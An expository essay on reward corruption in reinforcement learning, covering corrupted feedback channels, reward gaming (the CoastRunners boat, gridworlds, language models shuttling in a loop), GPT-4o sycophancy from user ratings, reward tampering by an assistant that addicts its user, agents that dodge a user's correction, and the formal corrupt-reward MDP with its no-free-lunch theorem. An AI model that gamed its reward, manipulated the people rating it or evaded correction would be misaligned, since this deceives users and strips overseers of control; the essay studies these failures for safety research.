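# Modelling the feedback channel in reinforcement learning with corrupted rewards

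## What a feedback channel is and what standard reinforcement learning assumes about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that brought higher rewards. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The reward might come from a line in a game's source code, a sensor on a robot, or a person who presses a button. The feedback channel is everything between the judgement of the agent's behaviour and the number that the learning algorithm receives. A fault anywhere in the channel can teach the agent something other than what its designers want, and the agent's own behaviour causes some of these faults.

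### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto (2018) explain it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office.

The robot has two *states*, a high battery and a low one. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, and, when the battery is low, to recharge. At each time step the robot observes its state and picks an action, then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The *transition* probabilities for the new state depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The *reward* is 1 for each can, and −3 if the battery dies and somebody has to rescue the robot.

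Sutton and Barto leave the probabilities as symbols, so this example uses round numbers. Searching brings in two cans per step on average, and waiting brings in one. A search drains a high battery to low half of the time. Searching with a low battery empties it half of the time, which gives a reward of −3. With a low battery, the expected reward on the step itself is therefore ½ × 2 + ½ × (−3) = −0.5 for searching, 1 for waiting and 0 for recharging.

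A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The *discount* rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the robot with a low battery should wait. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. From the same starting point, a robot that recharges whenever the battery is low and searches whenever it is high can expect about 12.4, because giving up a can now takes it to a state with higher expected rewards.

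The robot can learn without being given any of the probabilities. It can average the returns that followed each action in each state and increasingly favour the actions with higher averages. Practical algorithms are more elaborate, but they also get their information about the goal from the rewards they receive. In the textbook, the number of cans is the reward, but on a real robot a sensor in the bin would have to count them.

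### An assistant that learns from ratings

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind paper about agents that can interfere with their own feedback, uses an automated personal assistant as its running example. The assistant's job is to be useful to one user, and it learns from that user's ratings. The state is the state of the world, including the user and what is on the user's mind. Its actions include moving the mouse cursor and sending text to an application.

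In this feedback channel, the user forms an opinion of the day's help, turns it into a rating and enters it in a form. Software then stores the entry and converts it into a reward. The *true reward* measures how well the assistant is doing the intended task. Kumar and colleagues take this to be how satisfied the user is, judged by the preferences the user held before any manipulation. The *observed reward* is whatever reward the channel produces.

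The assistant can make its ratings diverge from the true reward. In the example of Kumar and colleagues, it makes the user dependent on addictive games, because a dependent user's preferences are easier to predict and satisfy. Training would favour this, as some invented figures show. Suppose an assistant that helps with the user's work gets a rating of 6 every day. If it pushes a game instead, it gets a 4 on the first day and, once the user is dependent, a 9 on every later day. At γ = 0.9, the helpful policy has an observed return of 60, and pushing the game has 4 + 0.9 × 90 = 85. By the user's original preferences, those later days might deserve only a 2 each, which makes the game's true return 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. The assistant needs no separate motive to deceive, because the arithmetic is the same as for the can robot and its charger, where a worse step now leads to a state with higher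 rewards.

Kumar and colleagues (2020) collected mixed evidence on how far software can shift people's ratings. They cite Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), who showed that recommendation algorithms can change how much people say they enjoyed films and jokes. On political polarisation, most large experiments up to 2020 had found fairly mild effects, in both directions.

### Secure feedback and accurate feedback

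The standard textbook account makes two assumptions that are easy to confuse. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of the reward as external to the agent because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. They also warn that the rewards must truly indicate what the designers want. For example, a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game.

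Kumar and colleagues name two assumptions about feedback. The *secure feedback* assumption is that the agent cannot influence how feedback is produced or transmitted. The *accurate feedback* assumption is that the feedback, before any interference, expresses what the designers want. If both hold, maximising the observed reward amounts to doing the task.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of insecure feedback, in which a hypothetical house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it deliver the maximum reward. The designers may have specified the reward flawlessly, so that a clean house would have earned the most with a working sensor, but the robot's behaviour has disabled the sensor. This is *tampering*, which means behaviour that changes the process producing or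 carrying the feedback.

The robot need not act with intent, though the word suggests it does. It may have wandered into the shower while exploring, and the reading will still lead it to return. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to tell an agent that actively interferes with its feedback from one that fails to preserve the conditions under which the feedback works. They can measure how far the signal that arrives differs from the signal sent.

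Secure feedback is often a fair assumption. A program that learns a game in a simulator usually has no move that alters the scoring code, and engineers can keep the computers that calculate a robot's rewards out of the robot's reach. The assumption is hard to defend when the agent has to handle parts of the feedback mechanism to do its job, as an assistant does when its work requires talking to the person who rates it.

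An agent can receive accurate feedback and still learn the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way. The score worked as its programmers wrote it, and nothing had interfered with it. This is an example of *reward gaming*, which means scoring well on a working but badly specified reward without doing the intended task.

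*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduces the race to a small grid in which the loophole is easy to calculate. The agent, a boat, loses 1 point per step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. If it steps on and off a single tile, it gains 3 points and loses 2 every two steps, which adds up to 50 points in a 100-step episode, the same as it would earn by doing laps of the track. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts net clockwise progress, and the shuttling boat scores zero on it. The loophole exists because a step backwards does not cancel the points from the step forwards.

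Language models can fall into the same trap. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented the grid as text to models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained them on the observed reward. The 7 and 14 billion parameter models ended up moving back and forth in the loop, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, though the 14-billion run had not fully converged. Full laps would have brought the hidden score to about 50. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the result to a failure of exploration, since the models found the loop at once and never tried a lap. That can only be part of the explanation. A much larger model, which sailed full laps without any training on the grid, reached 48 on the hidden score but only 24 on the observed one. The observed reward is nearly the same for both ways of playing, so training would have done little to reinforce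 full laps even if a model had tried one.

User ratings can be inaccurate as well as insecure. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further reward signal for an update of its model GPT-4o. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback. On that account the ratings were inaccurate, because a user can sincerely approve of a pleasant response that doesn't serve them well. If the model had also changed what its users liked, it would have been tampering with the same ratings.

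One system can break both assumptions at once. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that manages an economy and is rewarded based on indicators such as unemployment, inflation and GDP. The agent could influence the surveys so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment does not, which is tampering. Even if the surveys are accurate, a long list of indicators will probably omit things that matter, and the agent may sacrifice those to improve the indicators, which would be gaming.

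### One word for both failures

Everitt and colleagues call both failures *corruption*. Their reward corruption problem is to learn to optimise the true reward, at least approximately, from reward data that may be corrupt. The shower and the boat race are both instances of it. Kumar and colleagues study only tampering and assume accurate feedback throughout. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) also leave gaming aside in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They divide tampering into cases where the agent influences the reward function itself and cases where it influences the information the function receives about the world.

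The broad usage is partly justified, because an agent that sees only the observed reward gets the same kind of evidence in both cases, namely a state where that reward is high. Designers have more reason to distinguish the two cases, because they need different fixes. Sealing off the sensor would have kept the robot out of the shower, but it would not have changed what happened in the lagoon, where the agent already had no way to tamper with the score. The race needed a different scoring rule, which would not have prevented the short circuit.

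Some cases fall between reward gaming and tampering. In another of the grids by Leike and colleagues, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that *looks* watered. It can step into a bucket that covers its head, after which all the plants look watered. Leike and colleagues classify this as a slightly different form of reward gaming, while Çağatan and Zhao label the same grid as tampering. Both readings are defensible, because the designers chose an inaccurate reward based on appearances and the agent altered the reward function's input.

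### Why corruption is not noise

Most reinforcement learning methods can cope with a noisy reward, but Everitt and colleagues explain why they may not cope with a corrupt one. Suppose that vacuuming has a true reward, ṙ, of 0.6, and that the sensor adds a random error that averages zero to give the observed reward, r̂. Single readings vary, but the mean of a thousand will be close to 0.6, because r̂ is an unbiased estimate of ṙ. Now suppose that standing in the shower has a true reward of 0.1 and that the sensor reads 1 on every visit. The mean of a thousand readings is then 1, so more data makes the agent more certain of the wrong value.

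The agent's own choices make this worse because it returns to states where the readings are high, and so gathers more and more of its experience where the sensor is broken. A designer also cannot count on the error being small. Everitt and colleagues consider the assumption that true and observed reward always differ only slightly, but point out that all their examples violate it. The boat in its lagoon, for instance, has a high observed reward and a true reward of about zero. Biased or adversarial errors need their own formal models.

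Anyone who models a feedback channel therefore has to answer three questions. The first is who chooses the feedback. In the textbook, the reward comes from the environment, but the assistant's developer chose to train it on ratings. The second is how to represent corruption mathematically, since it can depend on where the agent is and what it has done. The third is what an agent can still learn, and which behaviour its training will reinforce, once the observed reward may differ from the true one.

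## Is the reward part of the environment or a choice of the agent's designer?

Researchers have treated the reward in four ways: as part of the environment, as a setting the designer tunes, as a measure of success with a separate training signal, and as something the agent computes for itself. Each gives the designer different options when the observed reward goes wrong.

### Reward from the environment

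Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent because they count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes parts of the same machine, such as a robot's motors and sensors. The agent may know exactly how its rewards arise and still face a hard task, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

Simulators follow the same convention. The learning program sends an action, and the simulator returns the next observation and a reward. Whoever writes the simulator decides both what counts as success and what the agent learns from. This makes algorithms easy to compare, because everyone works on the same task with the same signal. According to *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), researchers had largely taken reward functions as a given part of the problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*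 (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes a broader habit of modelling environments rather than agents, which it calls the environment spotlight. The convention continues in language-model training, where developers can buy tasks that come with a grader.

If the reward is treated as part of the environment, a designer can do little about a corrupt signal. In the boat-race grid by Leike and colleagues, the environment supplies both the observed reward and the hidden score. Kumar and colleagues object that it is unclear how an agent trained to maximise one reward function should learn to maximise a different one. Shuttling back and forth earns the same points as completing full laps in that grid, so no learning algorithm can infer from the points alone which the designers wanted. The problem would be much easier if the designer could also show the agent one full lap.

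### Reward as a setting the designer tunes

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the reward function as something to search for. They take the idea from evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but gave them rewards for eating and playing. In their framework, a *fitness* function F scores the whole history h of an agent's life, and the agent need not learn from F itself. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when agent A learns from it:

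r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

The expectation covers the random choice of an environment and everything that happens to A there while it learns from r.

In one experiment, the agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. Every function that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst, and the most successful penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. If the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent drank often and gained less fitness.

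A second experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gave a more extreme result. A simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm, which it can see only when it is on the same square. Once it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. With a reward of 1 for each worm and 0 otherwise, the bird ate about one worm on average, compared with about 61 when it moved at random. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently, and with it the bird ate about 409 worms.

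The obvious reward failed because the bird plans with a model that treats the current observation as the full state of the world. The model therefore predicts food in places where the bird has eaten before, and the bird gets stuck. The reward for novelty keeps it moving through the corridors.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, say that a designer who gives the agent their own goals has *confounded* the agent's goals with the designer's. Kumar and colleagues call this the *preference-parameter confound*, because one reward function both expresses the designer's preferences and serves as a parameter of the learning algorithm, much like the discount rate. The designer can change the agent's reward function without changing their own preferences.

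How much this helps depends on the agent's limits. In one experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird can see the worm from anywhere but can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. If it plans eight or more steps ahead, it can foresee a meal from every square, and the designer's own reward works as well as any other. With no planning, it moves randomly whatever the reward. Between these extremes, a tuned reward helps, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's.

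The conjecture assumes that the agent cannot tamper with its reward. If it could, an agent with unlimited foresight would also foresee the benefits of tampering. As agents become more capable, limited planning becomes a weaker reason for a separate training signal and corruption becomes a stronger one.

Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate what they want the agent to achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues accept this as a warning to people who write rewards by hand, since agents rewarded for subgoals often learn to reach those and never the final goal. They found their own reward functions through long automated searches that required the fitness of every candidate. They could count fitness in a simulator, but a developer of a personal assistant has no way to count it.

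### Separating evaluation from feedback

Kumar and colleagues also start from the observation that rewards have two uses in an MDP. They are used for *evaluation*, to indicate how well a policy does the intended task, and as *feedback*, to train the learning algorithm. Kumar and colleagues assign these uses to two roles, though one person may fill both. The environment designer sets the task and its true reward, and the agent designer chooses the learning algorithm and the feedback.

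| | True reward | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines it | Environment designer | Agent designer |
| Specifies the intended task | Yes | Not definitively |
| Used for evaluation | Yes | No |
| Known to the agent designer | Yes | Yes |
| Used for learning | No* | Yes |
| Visible to the agent | No* | Yes |
| Open to the agent's influence | No* | Yes |
| Efficient to compute | Possibly only in simulation | Yes |

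For the personal assistant, whoever poses the problem sets the true reward. The developer then chooses the feedback, such as ratings, demonstrations or answers to questions. Feedback is only evidence about the task, so it doesn't fully specify it. For example, a demonstration of one well-written email leaves open how to answer the next. The row on evaluation follows from this. A developer can't cite high average ratings as proof of success, because the true reward determines whether the assistant succeeded.

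In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues let designers put any knowledge into the source of the feedback, but not into the agent. Otherwise designers, who know the true reward, could build it straight into the agent. The rule reflects the position of users, who know their own preferences while an assistant has to learn about them through a channel.

The asterisks mark a case that seems to fit both columns. A developer may install a program that computes the true reward, or an approximation of it, and train the agent on the output. That output is an observed reward, because the agent sees it, learns from it and can influence it. If the agent alters the program, it changes the readings without changing the definition of success.

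A simulator can compute from its own state whether a boat has completed a lap, but no program can compute what a user would have wanted if nobody had influenced them.

### The argument for the split

Kumar and colleagues argue for separating the evaluation metric from the training signal. A standard MDP uses reward for both. If the reward signal reaches the agent through the world in which it acts, the agent may be able to influence it, so the evaluation metric may be unusable as a training signal. What to train on is then a separate decision.

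The double use of reward is a convention of the standard model, and the worm experiment shows that a designer can do better by dropping it. Practitioners often do this already when they add auxiliary rewards or expert demonstrations to improve performance.

An agent can influence its reward signal only if there is a path from its actions to the signal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give some examples in their 2019 paper on reward tampering. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use it to maximise the score directly. In a 1950s experiment, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep. Both examples show that such a path can exist, but neither involves a trained program that found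 one.

The argument doesn't apply where the agent's behaviour cannot affect its feedback, as in many simulators. Kumar and colleagues accept that it may also not apply to agents that learn only from data collected before they act. But they expect real deployments to alternate between collecting data and learning, which would let the agent's behaviour affect later feedback.

The evaluation metric may be unusable for training because the agent has a path to the signal or because nobody can compute the metric, as with the assistant. If neither reason applies, Kumar and colleagues themselves think it natural to train on the metric directly. In a sealed simulator, then, the agent's limits are the only reason to train on a different signal.

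It follows that training feedback is a separate decision, but none of the options is guaranteed to be good, because ratings, demonstrations and advice all have to pass through some channel that may be corrupted. Kumar and colleagues therefore leave the feedback function out of their model of the environment, the corrupt feedback MDP, so that designers can compare different kinds of feedback under the same corruption.

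### Whether there is a true reward to evaluate by

A sceptic can object that a true reward nobody can compute is a fiction. Whether the assistant failed also depends on how that reward is defined. Pushing the addictive game counts as a failure only if the true reward is based on the user's original preferences. An environment designer who based it on the later preferences would conclude that the assistant had served its user well.

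Everitt and colleagues similarly concede that nothing in a standard MDP determines whether a reward function has been tampered with. The modeller has to interpret some part of the world as the reward function and state the conditions under which it should match the intended one.

One reason to keep a true reward in the model is that nobody can say training has failed without some definition of success. Nobody has to compute that reward during deployment. In the worm experiment, fitness serves as the true reward. Kumar and colleagues also suggest a stricter test, in which the environment designer supplies a class of tasks and the agent can learn which one it faces only through feedback. A method that does well across the class does not depend on one stipulated reward. This test is good for comparing algorithms, but it cannot settle whether a particular assistant has served a particular user,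 because people may disagree about which of the user's preferences count.

A more practical objection is that people also measure success through a channel. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a trading firm and discovers subtle ways to change the function that computes net profit. The firm might believe it owns $1 million in assets that would sell for $10. Regularly selling everything would expose the error but cost too much. The owners' estimate of success is then as corrupt as the training signal. In the table, the true reward is beyond the agent's influence by definition, but any actual measurement of it belongs in the other column. A language model's test score, for example, can depend on how the examiners count cheating.

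Evaluation has some advantages over training because it can be done less often and can be more expensive. For instance, the owners could sell a random sample of assets once a year and keep the result out of the training data. Training would then give the system no practice in fooling the audit. The advantage shrinks if the owners repeatedly discard systems that fail and build on those that pass, because this selection is a slow form of training on the audit.

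### Reward computed inside the agent

Another response to an insecure reward signal is to do without it and let the agent work out the reward. The blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* makes a general case for placing the reward mechanism in the agent. No creature has direct access to its surroundings. A brain, for example, constructs colour from electrical signals, and the post argues that an agent must similarly infer its rewards from changes in the world.

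This is compatible with the textbook boundary, as Singh, Lewis and Barto's description of an animal shows. They divide the animal into a learner and an internal environment, which produces the reward signals, so the reward is inside the animal but outside the learner. For corruption, whether the learner's actions can change the reward matters more than whether it arises inside or outside the animal.

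Daniel Dewey's *observation-utility* agents, which he described in 2011, work without a reward signal. Such an agent has a utility function that assigns a value to a whole sequence of actions and observations. It predicts the sequences that each action might lead to, applies the function to them, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. A house robot built this way would gain nothing from short-circuiting a reward sensor in the shower, unless its utility function valued that reading. It might still put its head in the bucket that makes all the tomato plants look watered. To prevent this, the designers would need a function that assigns a low value to sequences in which the robot puts the bucket on.

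Kumar and colleagues group Dewey's proposal with *current-reward-function optimisation*, which applies the proposal to a reward function that can change. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain current-reward-function optimisation in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a grid of rocks and diamonds. The rule that diamonds earn reward is written on the floor in words that the agent can push around. Since there are more rocks than diamonds, a standard agent gets the most reward by pushing the reward word so that rocks earn reward, and then collecting rocks.

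The remedy is to give the agent *query access* to the reward function, so that it can look up the reward for any state it predicts. Let Θₜ be the rule in force at time t, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) the reward it assigns to state Sₜ. At time k, a standard agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps, so it scores each future state by the rule that will be in force at that step. A current-reward agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it scores every future state by the rule in force at time k. A future full of rocks scores low under the diamond rule, so the current-reward agent has no reason to move the word.

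Everitt and colleagues tested this with an agent that learned two value functions, one for rocks and one for diamonds. The rule on the floor determined which one it maximised. The standard agent tampered and had the higher observed reward, while the current-reward agent did much better at collecting diamonds. However, the designers already knew that the reward could only be about rocks or diamonds, and a personal assistant's reward function would not separate so easily into a few known goals.

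### When the current reward is wrong

Planning with the current rule protects whatever rule is in force, including a mistaken one. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues use a harder version of the grid to show this. The observed reward at each step is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants Θ_diamond to be 1 and Θ_rock to be −1, but they start the wrong way round. The user corrects both numbers if the agent passes by. Each number also has a tile that flips its sign when the agent stands on it. By flipping Θ_diamond and avoiding the user, the agent can make both numbers 1. A goal area with one rock and one diamond then has an observed reward of 2 per step and a true reward of 0.

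Everitt and colleagues work out the best policy in this grid for several kinds of agent.

| Agent | Reward function it plans with | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whichever is in force at each later step | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current-reward, expecting its later actions to follow later rules | The one in force now | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
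| Current-reward, planning as if today's rule will govern all its actions | The one in force now | Neither avoids the user nor flips the numbers, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | The intended one, inferred from what the user does | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | The one the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

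The two current-reward agents differ in whether they plan for changes to the reward rule. Such changes can make an agent's behaviour inconsistent over time. For example, it might carry rocks into the goal area, then have to carry them out again after meeting the user, who changes the rule. An agent that plans for this has a reason to preserve its current rule, so it walks round the user. It doesn't change the rule itself, but it stops the user from correcting it, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering.

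An agent that ignores the inconsistency gains nothing by either avoiding or visiting the user. It collects diamonds because it happens to pass the user, who stands next to its starting square. In a larger grid, the correction might never happen. Everitt and colleagues see a trade-off between the two designs, since one protects the reward function from accidents and the other lets people change it.

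The direct learner has a reason to seek correction, because it treats the intended reward as an unknown fact and the user's behaviour as evidence about it. Its designers must specify how that behaviour depends on what the user wants, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn this from experience. If the specification is wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as uninformative. The agent may also have too strong an incentive to gather information, which Everitt and colleagues mention could lead it to interrogate the user forcefully. The counterfactual agent avoids the specification problem but must accurately predict what the user would have done.

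Both of these learners are *uninfluenceable* in the sense of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, meaning that they learn the reward by learning facts about the environment. An agent therefore cannot steer the learning process towards a reward that is easier to earn.

### Whether an internal reward is any safer

A critic may object that calling the reward function part of the agent only changes its label, because the function is still stored in physical memory and is no better protected from tampering. Everitt and Hutter (2018) address this physical problem in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. In their model of an embedded agent, the agent's action and the state of the world can alter the policy itself, so no part of the agent is protected from change.

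Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expect a sufficiently capable agent to get round most attempts to isolate or encrypt its reward function. They therefore use current-reward planning to remove the agent's reason to tamper with the function, rather than to block access to it. The agent might score higher under an easier reward function, but its next action comes too late to change the current one. As long as the software really does plan with the current reward function, an agent that had the password to that function would have no reason to use it.

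Even under that condition, a fault or an outsider can still change the memory, and an agent that ignores future changes will not guard against them. Tampering with the inputs can make even an unchanged reward function give wrong rewards, and this needs separate remedies. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function does not directly affect the world. An agent that could show others its reward function might change the function to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

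Lang, Pope and Grietzer discuss a broader version of the relabelling objection in a short published dialogue. Lang imagines an agent that earns reward for winning a board game against people who cooperate only with friendly players. The reward function does not check for friendliness, yet training reinforces friendliness. Pope points out that rewarding "winning and being nice" would give the same rewards, because only nice players win this game. He concludes that no sharp line separates the reward function from the environment, and that how people label the two does not affect what the agent learns. Grietzer replies that the division is still useful to people who want to combine different reward functions with different environments.

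Pope is right about physical boundaries, but the distinction between evaluation and feedback still holds because it concerns how people use a reward. Suppose some opponents begin to cooperate with players who merely seem friendly. The program that awards points for winning is unchanged, but the agent now learns something else. People can identify this as a failure only by using a standard separate from the points.

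### Reward as a goal and reward as a cause

The dialogue starts from an essay in which Alex Turner argues that reward is not the optimisation target. On his account, a reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. The trained policy may pursue something that went along with reward, and need not represent reward or aim for it. For example, a model that learned friendliness in Lang's board game might be friendly without seeking reward.

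Whether reward is the agent's goal depends on the kind of agent. A current-reward agent looks up its reward function and searches for the plan with the highest total reward, so reward is its goal by construction. A neural network trained by adjusting it after each reward performs such a search only if training happened to produce one. Everitt and colleagues mostly analyse which actions would raise the observed reward, and they say that this will matter mainly for systems capable enough to use those actions. Whether a given network would try to tamper with its reward is a separate empirical question.

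Turner's claim also makes exploration important. Pope gives the example of a drug that someone would find very rewarding but never tries, so it never reinforces anything in them. Kumar and colleagues saw the same problem in their simulator, where agents could tamper with their feedback by moving the objects that stored it. When those objects were too far from the task's rewards, agents did not explore enough to learn that tampering was possible, so the experimenters had to adjust the distance.

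A corrupt channel can still do harm, because training reinforces behaviour that raised an assistant's ratings whether or not the assistant comes to care about them. Turner's claim also implies that a designer who has secured the channel and chosen an accurate reward cannot infer from that reward what the trained policy will pursue in new situations, and so has to evaluate the policy's behaviour.

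## The corrupt reward MDP and what cannot be learned in it

The corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) is a Markov decision process with an extra function that describes how the channel changes the reward in each state. Everitt and colleagues introduced it in their 2017 paper to work out how well an agent can do when it sees the observed reward but cannot see the true reward. They proved that no agent can do well in every case without some assumption about the corruption, then looked for assumptions that help.

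### The definition

A CRMDP is a tuple

μ = ⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C⟩

S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions and R a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and Ṙ(s) is the true reward of state s. The corruption function C takes a state and a true reward and returns the observed reward. With the state as a subscript, this gives

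R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s turns every true reward into 1 in the house robot's shower, but returns the true reward unchanged in a kitchen where the sensor works. A state is corrupt if its C_s can change the reward.

A state can include the condition of the equipment, so the model can represent lasting damage. For example, a kitchen with a wet sensor can be a different state from the same kitchen with a dry one. However, the corruption function C never changes, and the agent always knows which state it is in. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent's information about its state is also corrupt, or if its actions can alter C.

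The agent does not know T, Ṙ or C, only that its world belongs to some class M of CRMDPs. As in the textbook, the reward function is fixed as part of the environment. The designer can choose how the agent learns from R̂ but cannot switch to another kind of feedback.

*Regret* measures how much true reward the agent misses. Let G(μ, π) be the expected total true reward of policy π over t steps in world μ. Then

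Regret(μ, π) = max_π′ G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π)

where the maximum is over all policies, including those that suit this particular world. A robot that averages 0.1 per step where it could have had 0.6 has a regret of 0.5 per step. The *worst-case* regret of a policy is its highest regret in any world in the class.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues proved that if the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function, with possible rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1, then every policy has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy.

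The proof pairs each world μ with a mirror image μ⁻. The transitions are the same, but the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is therefore

C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(Ṙ(s)) = R̂(s)

which is the same as in the original. Since a policy chooses actions on the basis of what the agent observes, it behaves identically in both worlds. The true rewards of any state in the two worlds add up to 1, so over t steps

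G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t

Let H and L be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can get in μ. The highest total in μ⁻ is t − L. The policy's regret is H − G(μ, π) in μ and (t − L) − (t − G(μ, π)) = G(μ, π) − L in μ⁻. The two regrets add up to H − L, so at least one is (H − L)/2 or more. The worst policy in μ has regret H − L, so applying the argument to the world where H − L is largest completes the proof.

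For example, in a house with two states, a shower and a kitchen, the sensor reads 1 in both. Two possible worlds fit these readings. In the first, the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0, so the shower reading is wrong. In the second, the values are swapped, so the kitchen reading is wrong. A robot that spends a share p of its time in the shower has a regret per step of p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. Its worst-case regret is max(p, 1 − p), which is 1 if it always stays in the same room and reaches its minimum of ½ if it splits its time equally. No amount of experience can help it do better, because the sensor readings are the same in both worlds.

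Most people would guess that the shower is the faulty one because they know how water affects electronics, but the robot lacks that knowledge. Everitt and colleagues find the theorem unsurprising, because the observed reward has no connection to the true reward if every corruption function is possible. They take the theorem as a reason to state exactly how the two rewards are related.

The theorem concerns the worst case, but a designer might care more about the average. If a world and its mirror image are equally likely, the same pairing also shows that every policy averages exactly ½ per step. Any policy that does better on average relies on some reason to think one of the two worlds is more likely.

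### Limiting the corruption

Everitt and colleagues therefore add an assumption of *limited reward corruption*. It has two parts:

- The agent knows of a set S_safe of states that are not corrupt, such as those where it is back in the laboratory.
- At most q of the other states, S_risky, are corrupt.

Either part may impose no restriction, since S_safe may contain no states and q may be as large as the number of states. If the kitchen in the example were a safe state, the robot could trust its reading of 1 and stay there, because no state can have a higher reward.

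A second assumption is that the environment is *easy*, which requires three things. The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so it never gets trapped. It can also stay in any state for as long as it likes. Good states are common: for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half of them must have a true reward of 0.5 or more. This excludes worlds where the only good state is corrupt and has an observed reward of 0, so no agent could find it.

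Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to stay put is rare outside toy problems. They include it partly to strengthen their next negative result, which shows that agents can fail even in an environment this favourable.

### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

One natural remedy is to have the agent maximise the true reward and treat the observed reward only as evidence of it. Everitt and colleagues compare two idealised agents that assign a probability to every world in the class and update these probabilities as they observe more. The *RL agent* maximises the expected observed reward, and the *CR agent* maximises the expected true reward. The CR agent therefore gains nothing from a high observed reward that it believes to be false.

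Even so, there are easy environments with limited corruption in which both agents have a long-run worst-case regret per step of

1 − 1/|S_risky|

where |S_risky| is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

An example with ten rooms shows why. The robot can move between any two rooms in one step, and after visiting them all it has reward readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. It knows that at most two are wrong. In one possible world, the room that reads 1.0 is really worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 is worth 1. The RL agent moves into the room with the highest reading and earns 0.1 per step, when it could have earned 1. Its regret is 0.9, or 1 − 1/10.

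The CR agent calculates the expected true reward of each room. If it treats faults as uncommon, the room that reads 1.0 will probably still come out best, and the agent ends up there too. An agent that treats a perfect score as a likely fault might choose the room that reads 0.9, but the class also contains a world with the same readings where that room is the one with a true reward of 0.1. Whichever room the agent chooses, it cannot rule out the world in which that room is the worst.

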